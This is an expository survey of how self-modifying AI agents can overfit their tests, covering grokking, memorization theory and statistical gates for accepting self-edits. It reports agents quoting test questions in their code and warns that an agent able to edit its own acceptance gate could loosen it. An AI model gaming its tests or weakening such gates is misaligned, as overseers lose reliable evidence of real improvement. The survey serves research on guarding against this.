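Disco103 learned from about a hundred environments, whereas the transformers needed thousands of tasks. Gaspard trained a rule on only 16 artificial games, whose workings came from random neural networks. On four similar games not used in training, the rule closed 96% of the gap between random play and DQN. On each of six games designed by people, its average score was higher than the untrained rule's but lower than DQN's. These results come from a single training run, and two of the five Space Invaders agents did worse than the untrained rule.

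One likely reason for the difference is that such a learning rule takes actions, rewards and the agent's own predictions as input, so it has little room to store the solution to a particular game. Kirsch and colleagues note that restricting what a learner can represent, or hiding information from it, encourages learning over memorization and greatly reduces the number of tasks required. The number of environments a self-modifying agent needs therefore depends on what its improver can change. An improver that can only adjust a narrow learning rule may need only dozens, while one that can write anything into weights, code or memory may need thousands, because it is as free to memorize as the transformers were.

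The variety of training tasks matters as well as their number. An agent can still memorize a thousand mazes if each has a distinctive colour, and it learns little about other makers' mazes from a thousand layouts by one maker. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) shows, for a simplified class of problems, that enough of the right variety can even prepare a network for tasks outside the range it was trained on.

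However, the exact thresholds are a poor guide to working agents. Raventós and colleagues trained small networks from scratch on independent tasks that differed only in a short list of numbers, then tested them on new tasks drawn from the same distribution. They acknowledge that it is unclear how to divide ordinary text into tasks. It is also unclear how to divide an agent's work, since a hundred bugs in one code repository could count as a hundred tasks or closer to one.

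Agents built on language models also start with a great deal of knowledge. A one-line change to a prompt may bring out a general method the model already has, and finding that change could take far fewer than 8,192 tasks. But larger networks memorized more readily in the experiments by Wurgaft and colleagues, so an agent that trains its own weights might need more tasks than the small models did. Gaspard proposes an experiment that would help settle how much variety helps, in which one learner trains on a fixed set of games and another trains on a constant supply of new ones for the same number of steps.

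## Memorization and generalization in network weights

If the maze agent keeps its routes in a table, anyone can read them. But when the agent trains its own weights on solved mazes, the same millions of numbers store both routes and general methods. A perfect score on the training mazes could then come from memorized routes or from a general method.

### Fitting random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested how much an ordinary image classifier can memorize. They randomly labeled a training set of small photographs in ten classes, so a network could get the labels right only by memorizing each one. With the true labels, a standard network with 1.6 million weights scored 100% on the training photographs and 86% on new ones. With random labels, it again scored 100% in training, but 10% on new photographs, which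 is chance. On a harder collection, a larger network learned a million random labels from 1,000 categories with 95.2% accuracy.

Weight decay, which penalizes large weights, kept one of the network designs from fitting the random labels but did not stop the others. Fitting the random labels took only a few times as long as fitting the true ones, so an improver could not recognize memorization by slow training.

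*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why these results were puzzling. In the textbook explanation, a learner generalizes well because it can represent only simple functions, so if it fits the data, it has probably found a pattern. A network that can fit random labels has no such restriction, yet it still does well on new photographs when trained on true labels. Something in the training process must therefore favour the general solution when one exists.

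### Grokking and circuit efficiency

Researchers can watch a network move from memorization to generalization on small arithmetic problems. One such problem is addition modulo 113, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so 100 + 20 gives 7. There are 12,769 possible sums. A small transformer trained on some of them soon gets all of its training sums right and most of the others wrong. If training continues, its accuracy on the other sums can rise to 100% long after its training accuracy has stopped changing. This delayed generalization is called grokking.

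Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, attribute it to a competition between two circuits, or internal mechanisms. One stores the answers to the training sums. The other treats each number as an angle on a circle, adds the angles and reads off the result, which works for any pair. Training minimizes

prediction error + α × ½‖θ‖²

where θ is the weights and the second term is weight decay. Once every training answer is right, the network can still reduce its prediction error by becoming more confident, but this usually requires larger weights. A circuit is more efficient if it produces the same confidence with smaller weights. The memorizing circuit is quicker to learn and so appears first. If the general circuit is more efficient, training then gradually shifts weight to it.

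As with the route table and the planner, the outcome depends on the amount of data, but here the comparison is in the size of the weights instead of bits. The memorizing circuit needs larger weights with every extra training sum, while the general one does not. Varma and colleagues checked this by training some networks on random answers, which they could only memorize, and others on enough sums to learn the general method. As the data grew, the memorizing networks needed larger weights to reach the same confidence, and the others did not.

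There should therefore be a critical amount of data below which memorizing is more efficient than generalizing, and the theory predicts that a network that has generalized can return to memorizing. The researchers trained networks on all the sums and then continued training on a small subset. When the subset was below the critical size, accuracy on the remaining sums fell from 100% to nearly zero, an effect they call ungrokking. The strength of the weight decay did not affect the subset size at which accuracy dropped. Near the critical size, at least 6 of 200 networks ended up with middling accuracy, as expected if the two circuits were equally efficient.

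An agent that keeps retraining on a few recent failures could lose a general method through ungrokking, without learning anything that contradicts it, and its training score would stay perfect throughout. But Varma and colleagues expect sharp transitions only where a task has two distinct kinds of solution. Realistic tasks involve many circuits with different speeds and efficiencies, so the loss might be gradual.

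### Later tests of the account

Varma and colleagues acknowledged that grokking sometimes happens without weight decay, and suggested that ordinary training has a similar, weaker preference for efficient circuits. Later results are mixed. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) compares rules for updating weights on modular addition. Some rules led to grokking, while others left networks with near-zero accuracy on new sums after 15,000 passes through the data. The failed networks fit the account well because they kept large weights in directions that had no effect on the training answers, and weight decay would normally remove those weights.

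*When Data Falls Short* (Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi, 2025) shows that weight decay is not necessary for a network to generalize. A teacher network was trained on addition modulo 113 until it grokked, and a student network was then trained on addition modulo 107, partly to imitate the teacher. With only 20% of the sums, the student learned the general method even without weight decay, while its weights kept growing. Without a teacher, it still failed after twice as many steps. But the teacher already had the general method, and its outputs may have guided the student to it, so the result is weaker evidence about how a network finds such a method alone. It suggests that a successor can inherit a method from its predecessor using less data than it would need to discover it.

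*Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) describes a failure that the account does not cover. Networks that had grokked lost their accuracy on new problems after very long training without weight decay, even though the training data never changed.

Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, shift the question from which solution is cheaper to which one training reaches first. They trained small transformers on modular division and estimated that each weight could hold about 0.785 bits. Let f be the fraction of a network's capacity that it would need to store all its training answers. The number of passes through the data needed to memorize an equally large set of random answers was about

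12 × e^(11.1f)

A network that needs half its capacity to store the answers thus takes about 3,100 passes to memorize them, and one that needs a tenth takes about 37, so larger networks memorize faster. Networks with room to store every answer still generalized without memorizing first when generalizing was faster. Delayed generalization became consistent at roughly the network size where memorizing became faster than generalizing. The fitted formulas also implied that networks of any size would not consistently memorize first for moduli above about 168, and test results at 197 and 199 were consistent with this.

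The two solutions can also coexist in one network. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) studies networks trained on arithmetic with some wrong answers mixed in, and separates their outputs into a dominant frequency, which carries the general method, and a remainder, which carries the memorized answers. Such a network resembles the maze agent with both a planner and a route table, but its memorized answers can't simply be deleted as the table can.

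### Why rare cases may have to be memorized

In modular addition, one rule covers every case. Most real tasks have exceptions, and Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, proves that a learner may have to memorize some of them to do well on new data. He measures memorization by leaving an example out:

memorization of example i = P(correct on i, trained with i) − P(correct on i, trained without i)

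The value is high if the learner gets the example right only because it has seen the answer.

Suppose an agent finds a trapdoor that returns it to the start in exactly one of its 1,000 practice mazes. Remembering the trapdoor will help later if one maze in 1,000 has one, but not if that maze was a fluke. The agent can't tell which is true from a single example. If it ignores everything it has seen only once, it will therefore discard useful exceptions along with useless ones.

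Feldman's model divides the data into many groups of unknown frequency, such as species of bird within the class "bird". It assumes that the learner cannot predict the label of a group it has never seen. Then

expected error ≥ lowest possible error + τ × (expected number of once-seen examples that the learner gets wrong)

where τ is the expected frequency of a group that has appeared exactly once. The second term is large when rare groups make up much of the data. In an example with 50,000 groups, where the i-th most common has a frequency proportional to 1/i, about 17% of 50,000 training examples are the only ones from their group. A learner that does not fit them loses about 7 percentage points of accuracy.

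Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, looked for this effect in real photographs. They trained 2,000 networks on random 70% subsets of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and compared the networks that had seen a given image with those that had not. About 32% of the training images had a memorization value of at least 0.3. Removing these images lowered accuracy on new photographs by 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points for an equal number of random images. Feldman and Zhang also found 1,298 test images that each depended strongly on a single memorized training image, usually one that looked similar. Some of the memorized images were mislabelled, as the theory predicts.

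A memorized fact can also help a network with combinations that never occurred in training. In *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025) trained networks to add the values of three characters shown in pictures, some of which appeared only once. Networks that processed each picture separately could compute new sums containing two of these rare characters, provided they had memorized the training data. Networks with strong weight decay did much worse. Weight decay favours the general circuit in modular addition, but here it had removed facts that a general method needed as input.

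Memorizing an example is therefore different from task fitting. If remembering one trapdoor helps in other mazes with trapdoors, the gain persists on new tasks and counts as a capability gain. The size of the benefit depends on the data, however. The 2025 survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* notes that memorizing can hurt when many labels are wrong, and that it is unclear how far the theoretical results apply to more typical datasets.

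### How many bits the weights can hold

*How much can language models memorize?* separates the information a model stores about its particular training data, called unintended memorization, from the information it stores about the process that generated the data. To measure capacity, Morris and colleagues trained models on data with no general patterns to learn. GPT-style models stored about 3.6 bits per weight. On increasingly large datasets that did have structure, the models memorized until they reached capacity. Beyond that point, unintended memorization fell as the models began to generalize.

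Other estimates are lower. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, found that models store 2 bits of factual knowledge per weight. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) points out that this took 1,000 exposures to each fact, and that 100 exposures gave only 1 bit per weight. The estimates measure different things under different training, so they need not conflict. The increase with exposure also implies that repeated practice on the same tasks makes a model store more about them.

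Many agents train only an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a fixed model. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports storage of up to 2 bits per adapter weight and treats this as a lower bound. At that rate, an adapter with a million weights could store 25,000 maze routes of 80 bits each. A self-modifying agent will often practise on far fewer tasks than that, so limited capacity may not force it to generalize. But spare capacity does not prove that an agent has memorized its tasks, since Song and Ye's small networks had spare capacity and still generalized.

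### Agents that overfit their training levels

Reinforcement learning agents can store what to do in a particular place as well as labels. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated this with CoinRun, a platform game whose levels a program generates from random seeds, and with generated mazes in which the agent sees only its surroundings. They trained agents on a fixed number of levels and tested them on new ones from the same generator:

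| Game | Levels used in training | Score on training levels | Score on new levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | 100 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| CoinRun | 1,000 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| CoinRun | 16,000 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Mazes | 1,000 | 92.1 | 68.1 |
| Mazes | 16,000 | 99.2 | 87.5 |
| Mazes | 128,000 | 99.1 | 99.1 |

The number of training levels needed depends on the game. In CoinRun, 16,000 levels were enough to close the gap between training and test scores, but in the mazes a clear gap remained. As with meta-learners, more variety in training narrowed the gap. In a harder version of CoinRun, more variety eventually raised scores on the training levels too, perhaps because easy levels taught skills that the agents needed for difficult ones.

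A gap between scores on training levels and new levels can mislead without a baseline. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, compared agents with random play in ProcGen, a later suite of games with generated levels. In Heist, where the agent has to get past locked doors in a maze, long training on 200 levels raised the score on those levels to 6.94, compared with 3.54 for random play. On new levels, the agent started out no better than random play and its score did not change, so the improvement was almost entirely task fitting.

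In Miner, whether the agent appeared to generalize depended on how Keshari had it choose actions. When it sampled actions from its learned probabilities, it scored 5.93 on new levels, about five times the score of random play. When the same agent always took its most probable action, it scored 0.60, worse than random play. A tester who used only the second rule would have concluded that the agent had learned nothing that transfers.

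Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, ran a similar comparison with language models. They trained two models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, in one of five environments at a time, including a web shop, a simulated household and a crafting game. On average, the smaller model gained 51 points in the environment it was trained in and 3 points in the others, while the larger model gained 41 and 3. In the worst case, training in a grid world lowered the larger model's web shop score from 28.6 to 10.3.

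Stored answers cannot explain these results. Training the larger model only on the web shop's easy tasks raised its score on the hard ones by 60 points. It had evidently learned how the shop works, which helps with every task there but very little with tasks in a kitchen. As with the column names of one database, whether this counts as a capability gain depends on whether the tester holds out a few purchases or the whole shop.

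Training in several environments gave better results overall, but how realistic the environments are may matter less than one would expect. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) found that practice in Sokoban, a simple box-pushing puzzle, transferred better to a simulated science laboratory than practice in a more realistic household environment. It recommends environments that present a lot of information and require complex planning.

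### What reinforcement learning adds to a language model

The most common form of self-training for reasoning models uses problems with checkable answers. The model writes many attempts, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Scores on mathematics benchmarks rise, sometimes steeply, but researchers disagree about what the model has gained.

Part of the disagreement was about contaminated tests. Some models in the Qwen2.5 family improved on the MATH-500 benchmark even when the rewards were random. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave one of these models the first 60% of each question. It completed more than half of the questions word for word, but none of those in a benchmark published after its release. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards produced steady improvement. On MATH-500, training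 had probably helped the model retrieve answers it had already seen. A problem can therefore be in an agent's initial weights even if it never appears during self-modification.

A different dispute persists on clean problems. Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, compared models before and after training by whether at least one of k attempts succeeds. For a problem that a model solves with probability p, this is

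pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them with many attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that training mostly makes the model more likely to use solutions it could already produce, and that it narrows the range of problems the model can solve at all.

Two problems are enough to reproduce the pattern. Suppose training raises the chance of success on one from 30% to 90%, but lowers it on the other from 2% to zero:

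| | Average with 1 attempt | Average with 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 16% | 99.7% |
| After training | 45% | 50% |

Both columns are correct. The trained model is better for someone who needs an answer at the first attempt, and the original is better for someone who can check hundreds of attempts.

More attempts also make it more likely that a model will guess the right answer by chance. Answers in the AIME, a mathematics competition that these studies often use, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, therefore counted an attempt as correct only if its reasoning was correct too. By that measure, the trained model stayed ahead even with many attempts. Written reasoning is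 imperfect evidence, though. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) cut the reasoning short at different points to see whether the answer changed, and found that rewarding only final answers does not ensure that the answer depends on the reasoning.

*ProRL* (Liu and colleagues, 2025) challenges Yue and colleagues more directly. It trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for much longer than usual, on logic puzzles and code as well as mathematics. The trained model solved some problems that the base model had failed on every attempt, and it gained most where the base model was weakest. This part of the dispute is about the length and variety of training, and changing the measure would not settle it. Still, the claim that an ability is new depends on a finite number of failures by the base model. A model with a one in 1,000 chance of solving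 a problem on each attempt has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row.

This dispute matters less than it seems for telling capability gain from task fitting. A model that once needed 50 attempts to solve a typical new problem and now needs one has amortized a search, and the gain persists on problems it never practised. Yue and colleagues' result matters more for how far repeated rounds of self-training can improve a model. A model learns from its successes, so a problem it never solves gives it nothing to reinforce. It can make progress on such a problem only if practice on others raises its chance of success above zero, or if it gets outside help.

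## Selecting many self-modifications on the same tests

A self-modifying agent can overfit its tests without deliberately storing any answers. Many such agents propose a change, run the tests, and keep the change if the score goes up. Every score depends partly on luck, so keeping the changes with the highest scores tends to favor the lucky ones. After enough rounds, the modified agent does better on those tests than on similar ones.

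### The best of 100 equal candidates

Suppose an agent writes 100 versions of its planner, all exactly as good as the original. Each version's measured score is its true score plus independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 2 points, about what one would expect from 625 pass-or-fail tasks when the agent solves half of them. About two thirds of the versions score within 2 points of their true score, but the agent keeps only the version with the highest score. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen version's score is about 5 points too high on average. With 10 versions the average error is about 3 points, and with 1,000 it is about 6.5.

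Some of this luck comes from randomness in the agent's behaviour, and rerunning the winner will expose it. The rest comes from the choice of tasks, because one version happens to suit those 625 better than the other versions do. Rerunning the winner on the same tasks reproduces that advantage, so detecting this kind of luck requires new tasks.

Real candidates also differ in quality. If their true scores vary with a standard deviation of 2 points as well, the winner appears about 7 points above average, and half of that lead is real:

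real share = variance of true quality ÷ (variance of true quality + variance of noise)

*VideoHarness-SRSI* (2026) studied harnesses that answer questions about videos and estimated the share of the lead that carries over to new questions. This share fell from 0.54 to 0.30 as the improver received richer feedback. The scores were equally reliable in every condition, so noise alone cannot explain the fall. Improvers that could see the questions also quoted them in their code up to 1.55 times as often as chance would predict. The evolved harnesses scored 2 to 3.2 points higher on the selection questions than on new ones, while harnesses written by people showed no such gap.

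Choosing the top scorer can also mean missing a better candidate. In *Beneath the Surface*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined four pools of evolved agents. In every pool, an agent other than the top scorer gave the largest average improvement.

### Adaptive reuse of test data

If an agent designs all its candidate modifications before testing any of them, a statistician can correct for lucky scores based on the number of candidates. But a self-modifying agent usually uses earlier scores to design each new candidate, so the candidates depend on the test data.

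In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) showed how much selecting on held-out data can inflate a score. They simulated 10,000 training cases and 10,000 held-out cases, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random yes-or-no label, so no classifier could truly beat 50%. The simulated analyst kept attributes whose correlation with the label was large enough, and had the same sign, in both sets. A classifier that took a vote of 500 such attributes scored over 63% on the held-out cases.

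About one in 20 of the 10,000 attributes, or 500, passes both checks by luck. Each has a correlation of only about 0.015 with the held-out labels, but they all favor the correct labels on the same cases, so their small advantages add up when their votes are combined. The single best attribute would have scored only about 52%. An agent that checks one small edit after another on the same tests, and keeps those that pass, is in the same position as this analyst.

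Dwork and colleagues' remedy is Thresholdout, a program through which the analyst must query the held-out data. For each query, it compares the average result on the training data with the average on the held-out data. If they differ by less than a threshold plus random noise, it returns the training average, which reveals almost nothing about the held-out cases. Otherwise it returns the held-out average with noise and deducts one from a fixed budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out. In a simulation with looser settings than the proof requires, Thresholdout kept the analyst from overfitting, and the analyst still found a good classifier when 20 attributes did carry information.

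A second argument from the same paper uses description length. If all earlier replies together take k bits, the analyst could have seen at most 2^k histories. A test that would mislead with probability β under any one fixed history therefore misleads with probability at most 2^k × β, and the factor of 2^k stays small when the replies are short.

Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, apply this kind of counting to self-modifying agents. Under their method, REUSE, the improver learns only which candidate the gate promoted, if any, and never sees a score. Suppose there have been p promotions before round t, with K candidates per round. To keep the chance of any false promotion in the whole run below α, each comparison gets an error level of

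δ = α ÷ [ t(t+1) × (p+1)(p+2) × C(t−1, p) × K^(p+1) ]

where C(t−1, p) is the number of ways to place the p promotions among the earlier rounds. This level shrinks extremely fast, but the gain a candidate must show grows only with the square root of ln(2/δ). Take 10,000 tests, eight candidates per round, an α of 5%, and candidates that differ from the current system on a tenth of the tests. The smallest gain that the method can reliably detect rises from 1.2 points in the first round to 3.1 points in round 100 after five promotions.

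Sun and colleagues tested this on a program that classifies forest cover, with 200 rounds per run. Up to 20.7% of promotions were false with other statistical gates and the selection rules of existing systems, but none were with REUSE. Its final systems came within 0.04 percentage points of the best competitor.

### Limiting what the agent can become

Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, restrict the range of successors an agent can reach, not the information it receives. They measure this range by its Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. A set of yes-or-no rules shatters a group of cases if every possible pattern of answers to those cases matches at least one rule in the set. The VC dimension is the size of the largest group the set can shatter. If it is 1,000, there are 1,000 cases for which, whatever the right answers are, some rule in the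 set gets them all right.

In their example, an agent sorts numbers between −1 and 1 into two classes by the sign of a polynomial:

answer(x) = sign(w₀ + w₁x + w₂x² + … + w_d x^d)

When d is 1, the answer can change only once along the line, so the agent can produce any pattern on two points, but not yes, no, yes on three. A polynomial of degree d can change sign at most d times, so the VC dimension is d + 1. The agent can switch to a different training method, which changes how it looks for the numbers w but adds no rules. It can also add rules by raising d by one whenever this increases its utility. With 20 distinct training points and a degree of 19, it can fit any labels.

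The policy-reachable family contains every rule in every class that the agent could reach under its own procedure for accepting modifications. Wang, Dorchen and Jin prove that this family is learnable if and only if there is a finite K such that

VC(policy-reachable family) ≤ K

A family of rules is learnable if, for any desired accuracy and confidence, some number of examples is enough, whatever distribution they come from, to find a rule almost as good as the best in the family. The agent's family is learnable if the agent caps d, but if it can raise d forever, no number of examples is enough for every distribution, even if each increase looked like an improvement at the time.

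The cap has to cover the whole family. A table of stored yes-or-no answers is a single fixed rule, so its VC dimension is zero, but the family of all the tables an agent could write can match any answers to any set of tests.

The theorem rules out a guarantee of good generalization, but it does not imply failure. Wang, Dorchen and Jin accept that a model with very high capacity may still generalize well. Their proof that some agents will increase their capacity without limit assumes a utility function that rewards capacity itself. An agent rewarded only for fitting a fixed set of examples would have no reason to increase its capacity once it fitted them all.

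### The Two-Gate rule

To stay on the safe side of this boundary, Wang, Dorchen and Jin propose accepting a modification only if it passes two gates:

validation: measured error of new ≤ measured error of old − (2ε + τ)

capacity: the new class of rules lies inside G, where VC(G) ≤ K

G is a family that someone fixes before seeing any validation result, and τ is the margin of real improvement required. The allowance for error in the measurements, ε, is proportional to

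√( (K + ln(1/δ)) / n )

for n validation cases and a failure probability of δ. It counts twice because the old version may have been unlucky and the new one lucky:

true error of new ≤ measured error of new + ε ≤ measured error of old − ε − τ ≤ true error of old − τ

With probability at least 1 − δ, the allowance covers every rule in G at once, so the bound holds whichever candidate the agent chooses from G, however often it reuses the same cases. The size of the allowance depends on which rules the agent could adopt, whereas under REUSE it depends on how much the improver could have learned about the tests.

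With all constants set to 1, a capacity of 100, 10,000 validation cases and a failure probability of 5%, ε is about 0.10. An edit with a margin of 0.02 then needs a measured gain of about 0.22. Reducing ε to 0.01, so that a gain of 0.04 would be enough, requires about a million validation cases.

Each accepted edit lowers the true error by at least τ, which also limits the number of edits. With τ = 0.02, an agent that starts with an error of 0.40, in a family whose best rule has an error of 0.10, can make at most 0.30 ÷ 0.02 = 15 edits. The validation gate in this example allows at most two, because the measured error starts at no more than about 0.50 and must fall by 0.22 each time on the same cases.

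### What the guarantee assumes

The validation cases must be independent draws from one fixed distribution, and the guarantee covers only new cases from that distribution. If all the mazes come from a maker who puts the exit in the east wall, a successor that relies on this habit can legitimately pass both gates.

Working agents often violate the assumption that tests are independent. An agent that keeps its memory between tests may do better on the tenth because of what it retained from the first nine. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) points out that resetting the agent once before the evaluation does not make the later records independent. An agent's edits can also change the distribution on which the gate judges them. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) addresses this problem by combining several established corrections, but does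 not prove that the combination is safe. According to *When Better Gets Worse* (2026), an evaluation can also be accurate for policies in general but unreliable for the particular updates an agent proposes.

The agent must also be unable to weaken the gate. If it can edit the rule for accepting edits, it can lower the margin or raise the cap, and it may have reason to, because a looser gate accepts more changes that raise its measured utility. Wang, Dorchen and Jin suggest making the gate unchangeable, enforcing it from outside, or requiring every change to the gate to preserve the capacity limit. The last option needs something to check that requirement, and they do not claim to have solved this regress.

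Finally, the capacity has to be bounded. This is easy for polynomials but harder for an agent that may change its prompts, tools and code together, because limits on each part need not limit the combination. Wang, Dorchen and Jin leave designing a practical measure of capacity as an open problem.

### The Statistical Gödel Machine

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, replace the Gödel machine's proof of improvement with a statistical test. The agent may use any data it likes to develop a candidate. It then freezes the candidate and compares it with the current version on newly drawn cases. The k-th candidate to reach this stage gets an error level of α_k, and all the levels together must not exceed δ. One suitable schedule is

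α_k = δ ÷ (k(k + 1))

With a δ of 5%, the first candidate gets 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the tenth 0.05%. The chance that the agent ever accepts a change that isn't an improvement is then at most 5%, however many changes it tries. As with the Two-Gate rule, the agent must not be able to edit the test, the data behind it or the record of how much of δ has been used.

Wu and colleagues demonstrated two steps with an image classifier. The first candidate, trained further at a lower learning rate, was right where its parent was wrong on 3,941 of 25,000 draws and wrong where its parent was right on 954, so the gate accepted it. The next candidate had gained 0.43 points on the development images, but on fresh draws it was right where its parent was wrong 401 times and wrong where its parent was right 405 times, so the gate rejected it. On a separate set of images, it later scored only 0.04 points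 higher than its parent.

The draws in both steps came from one pool of 49,968 images, and the certificate covers accuracy only on that pool. A successor that had stored the label of every image in the pool would have earned its certificate. Keeping development and test data separate therefore matters here as much as the statistics.

The error budget also has drawbacks. In a simulation where the agent adjusted a numerical method, accepting whatever did well in a quick trial led to at least one useless or harmful change in 76.5% of runs. The full procedure led to none in 2,000 runs, but used about nine times as many evaluations. Testing each candidate separately at the 5% level also led to none, with slightly fewer evaluations than the full procedure. In a second set of simulations, the shared budget cut the proportion of runs with an error from 3–4% to at most 0.2%. But the agents ended up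 with lower utility, because the gate rejected more good changes and nearly all the errors it prevented were changes with no effect.

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) found a similar problem in agents that modify their harness. Its experiments ran for 30 rounds with only 200 validation examples, using two language models on three benchmarks. The paper's own gate, TRUST, limits the share of accepted changes that are harmful, rather than the chance of accepting any harmful change. The table shows results averaged over the six combinations of model and benchmark, with gains measured on tasks not used for selection.

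| Gate | Final gain (points) | Accepted changes that were no improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Accept any higher score | 23.6 | 45.6% |
| Separate test for each candidate (PACE) | 22.4 | 1.1% |
| Statistical Gödel Machine, Bernstein test | 0.0 | none accepted |
| Statistical Gödel Machine, Hoeffding test | 2.8 | 0% |
| TRUST | 24.8 | 2.8% |

The two versions of the Statistical Gödel Machine accepted only three changes in total across all runs, because almost no change could meet their standard with so few examples. The agents that accepted any change that raised the score finished close to the top, although nearly half of the changes they accepted didn't help or did harm. Most of those mistakes must have been small compared with the real gains. TRUST's formal guarantee is much weaker than its results. At the settings used, the guarantee is only that, on average, no more than 30% of accepted changes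 will lose 10 points or more.

### How much reused benchmarks mislead in practice

Researchers have reused some public benchmarks for years, so the theory gives reason to expect severe overfitting. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, checked this by building new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy on the new sets fell by 11 to 14 points for ImageNet and 3 to 15 for CIFAR-10.

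The best models tended to lose less accuracy on the new images than weaker ones did, and the ranking hardly changed. If researchers had gradually tuned their models to the old test images, the newest models should have lost the most. On CIFAR-10, the top model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, and an older one fell from 93.0% to 84.9%. Each point gained on the old test set corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new set for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 for ImageNet. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder and that reusing the old ones had done little harm.

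This method cannot detect fitting to the labelling procedure, because the new sets were labelled the same way as the old ones. In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) collected more careful labels for the original ImageNet images and found that the gains of recent models were substantially smaller when measured with these labels. The models had apparently adapted to quirks of the original labelling procedure, which is part of the environment, as the images are.

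Competitions on the website Kaggle give a cleaner comparison. Entrants see their scores on a public part of the test set, while a private part decides the winner. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 competitions. They agreed closely, even in a competition with 35,000 submissions. Among the top tenth of submissions, any effect of overfitting was typically below one percentage point. The clearest exceptions had defective or very small test sets, including one with a public set of 90 examples and one that drew all its data from seven people. *The Ladder* (2015) also used a leaderboard designed to resist overfitting to recompute the rankings of a Kaggle competition on photo quality, and the order barely changed.

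Some individual entrants are exceptions. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a team in a competition on detecting the Higgs boson that adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score. The team led the public ranking but came eighth in the final one. *MLE-bench* (2024), a benchmark that tests AI agents on past Kaggle competitions, uses the private rankings because submissions sometimes overfit the public ones.

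A self-modifying agent is more like that team than the average entrant. It can try changes automatically until its budget runs out, and it may see the text of the tests as well as a score. Its test sets are also usually much smaller. Roelofs and colleagues suggest at least 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum. If 100 equally good candidates each solve about half the tests, the top scorer looks about 1.3 percentage points better than it is on 10,000 examples, and about 9 points better on the 200 that Gao and colleagues used for validation.

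## Tests that separate a stored solution from a general method

Larger test sets and stricter gates reduce the role of luck, but a successor that has stored the answer to every task in the test pool will still pass. A tester can catch such a successor by changing the problem so that the old answer becomes wrong. Psychologists have long used such tests to find out whether a rat presses a lever to get a particular food or only because pressing was rewarded before.

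### Changing the goal

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one type of food and gave them a second type regardless of what they did. They then gave some rats an aversion to the lever food and others an aversion to the free food. When the rats could press the lever again, those with an aversion to the lever food pressed less than the others. Later checks confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong, so the difference depended on which food the rats associated with pressing.

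The lever delivered no food during this test, so the rats could not learn on the spot that pressing now led to something unpleasant. A rat had a reason to press less only if it combined two things it had learned separately: that the lever produces this food, and that this food is now unpleasant. A rat that had stored only the rule "press when the lever is there" would have kept pressing. Psychologists call such a stored response a habit and the more flexible behaviour goal-directed action.

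Adams and Dickinson's rats were goal-directed. *Motivational Mechanisms and Outcome Expectancies Underlying the Approach Bias toward Addictive Substances* describes prolonged training as one way to turn goal-directed actions into habits. But *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* points out that in many studies actions did not become habits even after extensive training. Researchers therefore have to test what an animal has stored, because they can't infer it from the amount of practice.

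To test the maze agent this way, we can move the exits in the 100 old mazes and mark their new positions on the maps. If the route table identifies mazes by their walls alone, the successor walks to the old exits and fails all 100. The original planner still solves about 70, provided the new exits are no harder to reach. Withholding food corresponds to blocking self-modification during the test, since the agent could otherwise spend another night writing a new table. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) calls this offline evaluation, in which the system learns on training tasks and then faces held-out tasks with further updates switched off.

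### Changing where actions lead

A second animal test, contingency degradation, changes the link between an action and its outcome, whereas devaluation changes what the outcome is worth. The experimenter starts giving the food whether or not the animal presses the lever. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* explains that animals then press less, which shows that they keep track of what their actions cause.

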